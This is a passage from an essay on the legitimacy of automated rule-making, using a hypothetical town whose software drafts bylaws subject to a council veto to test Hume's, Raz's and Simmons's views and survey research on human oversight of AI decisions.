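Hume attacks consent partly because he thinks allegiance does not depend on it. He divides moral duties into those that people perform from natural feeling, like caring for their children, and those they perform because society would collapse otherwise. Keeping promises and obeying a government both belong to the second group, so he sees nothing to gain from basing allegiance on a promise. He holds that people must obey because society could not otherwise subsist. Anyone who says they must obey because they promised still has to explain why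 they must keep promises, and Hume thinks the only explanation is that society needs them to, which already explains allegiance directly. Pitkin agrees that promising is no more basic than obeying authority.

The clerk can then tell the resident more briefly that she should pay because a town cannot keep its streets safe if its residents obey only the bylaws they like. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves out the council and would apply equally in a town where the system's drafts took effect with no veto.

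Hume's argument also supports a duty to obey some government better than a duty to obey a particular one. He says the general obligation is very strong, but that it is often uncertain which prince or form of government people owe it to. He gives considerable weight to whoever already holds power, because changes of government cause disorder. Five years of settled practice would therefore count in the drafting system's favour. But the town could go back to voting on bylaws without a revolution, so Hume's reason for keeping the existing system is weak here.

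Modern versions of the argument are more specific about results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an instrumentalist theory on which an authority is legitimate to the extent that it leads people to carry out duties they already had. In Raz's version, an authority is legitimate for a person if she would act better on the reasons that apply to her by following it than by relying on her own judgment. By this standard, the town might have authority over fire safety, where the system has more information than most residents, but not over how they decorate their front gardens.

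For an instrumentalist, the veto matters if it improves the bylaws. It does so if the council catches half of the bad drafts, but if the council catches none, the veto only adds 30 days. The council might even make the bylaws worse by striking out good drafts to please a few friends, and its veto would then reduce the town's authority. If the system became much better than the council at judging bylaws, a strict instrumentalist would have to favour abolishing the veto.

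Many people will find that hard to accept. Estlund describes inferring that someone may give orders because they know best as the expert/boss fallacy, and Simmons makes much the same point with his example of the useful business. An instrumentalist can answer that results include more than well-drafted rules. Residents who can object may be safer from a future system that drafts badly, and may keep the skills needed to replace it. This seems right, but these benefits also depend on a veto that people are able and willing to use.

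### Automated decisions and the people behind them

Most research on automated decisions has asked whether they are fair. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) think the first question is who has the right to make them. They treat legitimacy as a relation between the people who hold power through a system and the people subject to it. Those who hold power include the system's designers, whose choices can amount to policy. For example, when American courts began to use the COMPAS risk score in pretrial detention decisions, the company that built it gained influence that had belonged to the state.

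They conclude that consent often won't make such systems legitimate, because people don't understand them and can't avoid them. They are cautiously more hopeful about democratic authorisation. They accept that a body with legitimate authority can often use a new tool without seeking fresh approval, unless the tool changes who holds power or what kind of power they hold. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI creates any new need for legitimation where it only works within institutions that already coerce people.

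In the town's case, both sides could be partly right. Nobody expects a council to seek a new mandate when it hires a different lawyer to draft its bylaws, and replacing the lawyer with software might be no different if the council still voted on the result. The residents' position changed because of the rule that a draft takes effect unless someone stops it, and that rule would need a justification even if the drafter were human.

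### What people think of a human with the last word

In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge European Union decisions made by elected institutions alone (the current arrangement), by an AI system alone, or by the two together. Participants tended to regard the AI system alone as illegitimate. They rated the mixed arrangement as highly as the current one for its process and results, but thought the current one gave citizens more of a say.

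In a survey that varied descriptions of public decisions, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) found that people considered an algorithm's decisions more legitimate when humans oversaw it, even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. The gain was largest for serious matters such as parole and policing.

Public opinion can also change on its own. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The surveys offered four levels of human control, including one very close to the town's, in which the AI decides and a person can step in. Support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18 to 26 percent, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent. The surveys cannot show how much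 of the change ChatGPT caused.

Better explanations of other people's views can also make decisions seem more legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people on workplace policies such as a higher minimum wage. Some participants could explore a display of what people had told an AI interviewer about their lives, and listen to recordings. Those participants found the decisions more legitimate and trusted them more, even though everyone saw decisions go against what they had said they wanted. This may be entirely reasonable, since hearing why others disagree is a good reason to think better of a process. But a similar display could make people just as comfortable with a process that ignored them.

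The town could easily raise its own legitimacy ratings by printing "Reviewed by your elected council" at the top of every bylaw. If Waldman and Martin's result holds there, residents would see the bylaws as more legitimate whether the council had read all 400 drafts or none. The higher ratings would therefore be no evidence of whether the council had read them.

Simmons has a more basic objection to measuring legitimacy by what people believe. Calling a government legitimate is a claim about its rights rather than its subjects' feelings, just as calling an act wrong is a claim about the act rather than the speaker's dislike of it. If belief were enough, a government could acquire the right to rule by indoctrinating people. A government could also have the right to rule but be unpopular because its citizens were misinformed, so the fall in the Swiss figures doesn't show that anyone's authority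 shrank between 2022 and 2023.

People's beliefs can still be evidence of legitimacy when they respond to what makes an authority legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public opinion is sometimes a rough guide, but think it is an especially poor one for automated systems. People stop questioning what they use every day, numbers look objective, and companies often keep secret how their systems work. (Actually depending on an authority may also affect how people judge it.) Stone and Mittelstadt note that Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They still think perceived legitimacy is worth studying, partly because organisations that need public support can be pushed into behaving better. On Hume's account, perceived legitimacy also matters because a town that everyone ignores cannot provide the order that justifies obeying it.

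The town could test whether residents' trust in the bylaws depends on how well the council checks them. Every year, it could publish the results of the test drafts and ask residents how far they trust the bylaws. If trust fell in a year when the council caught only five of 60 faults, and recovered when it caught 50, the clerk could learn something about the council from the residents' opinion. If trust stayed the same, residents would probably be responding to the words at the top of the page.
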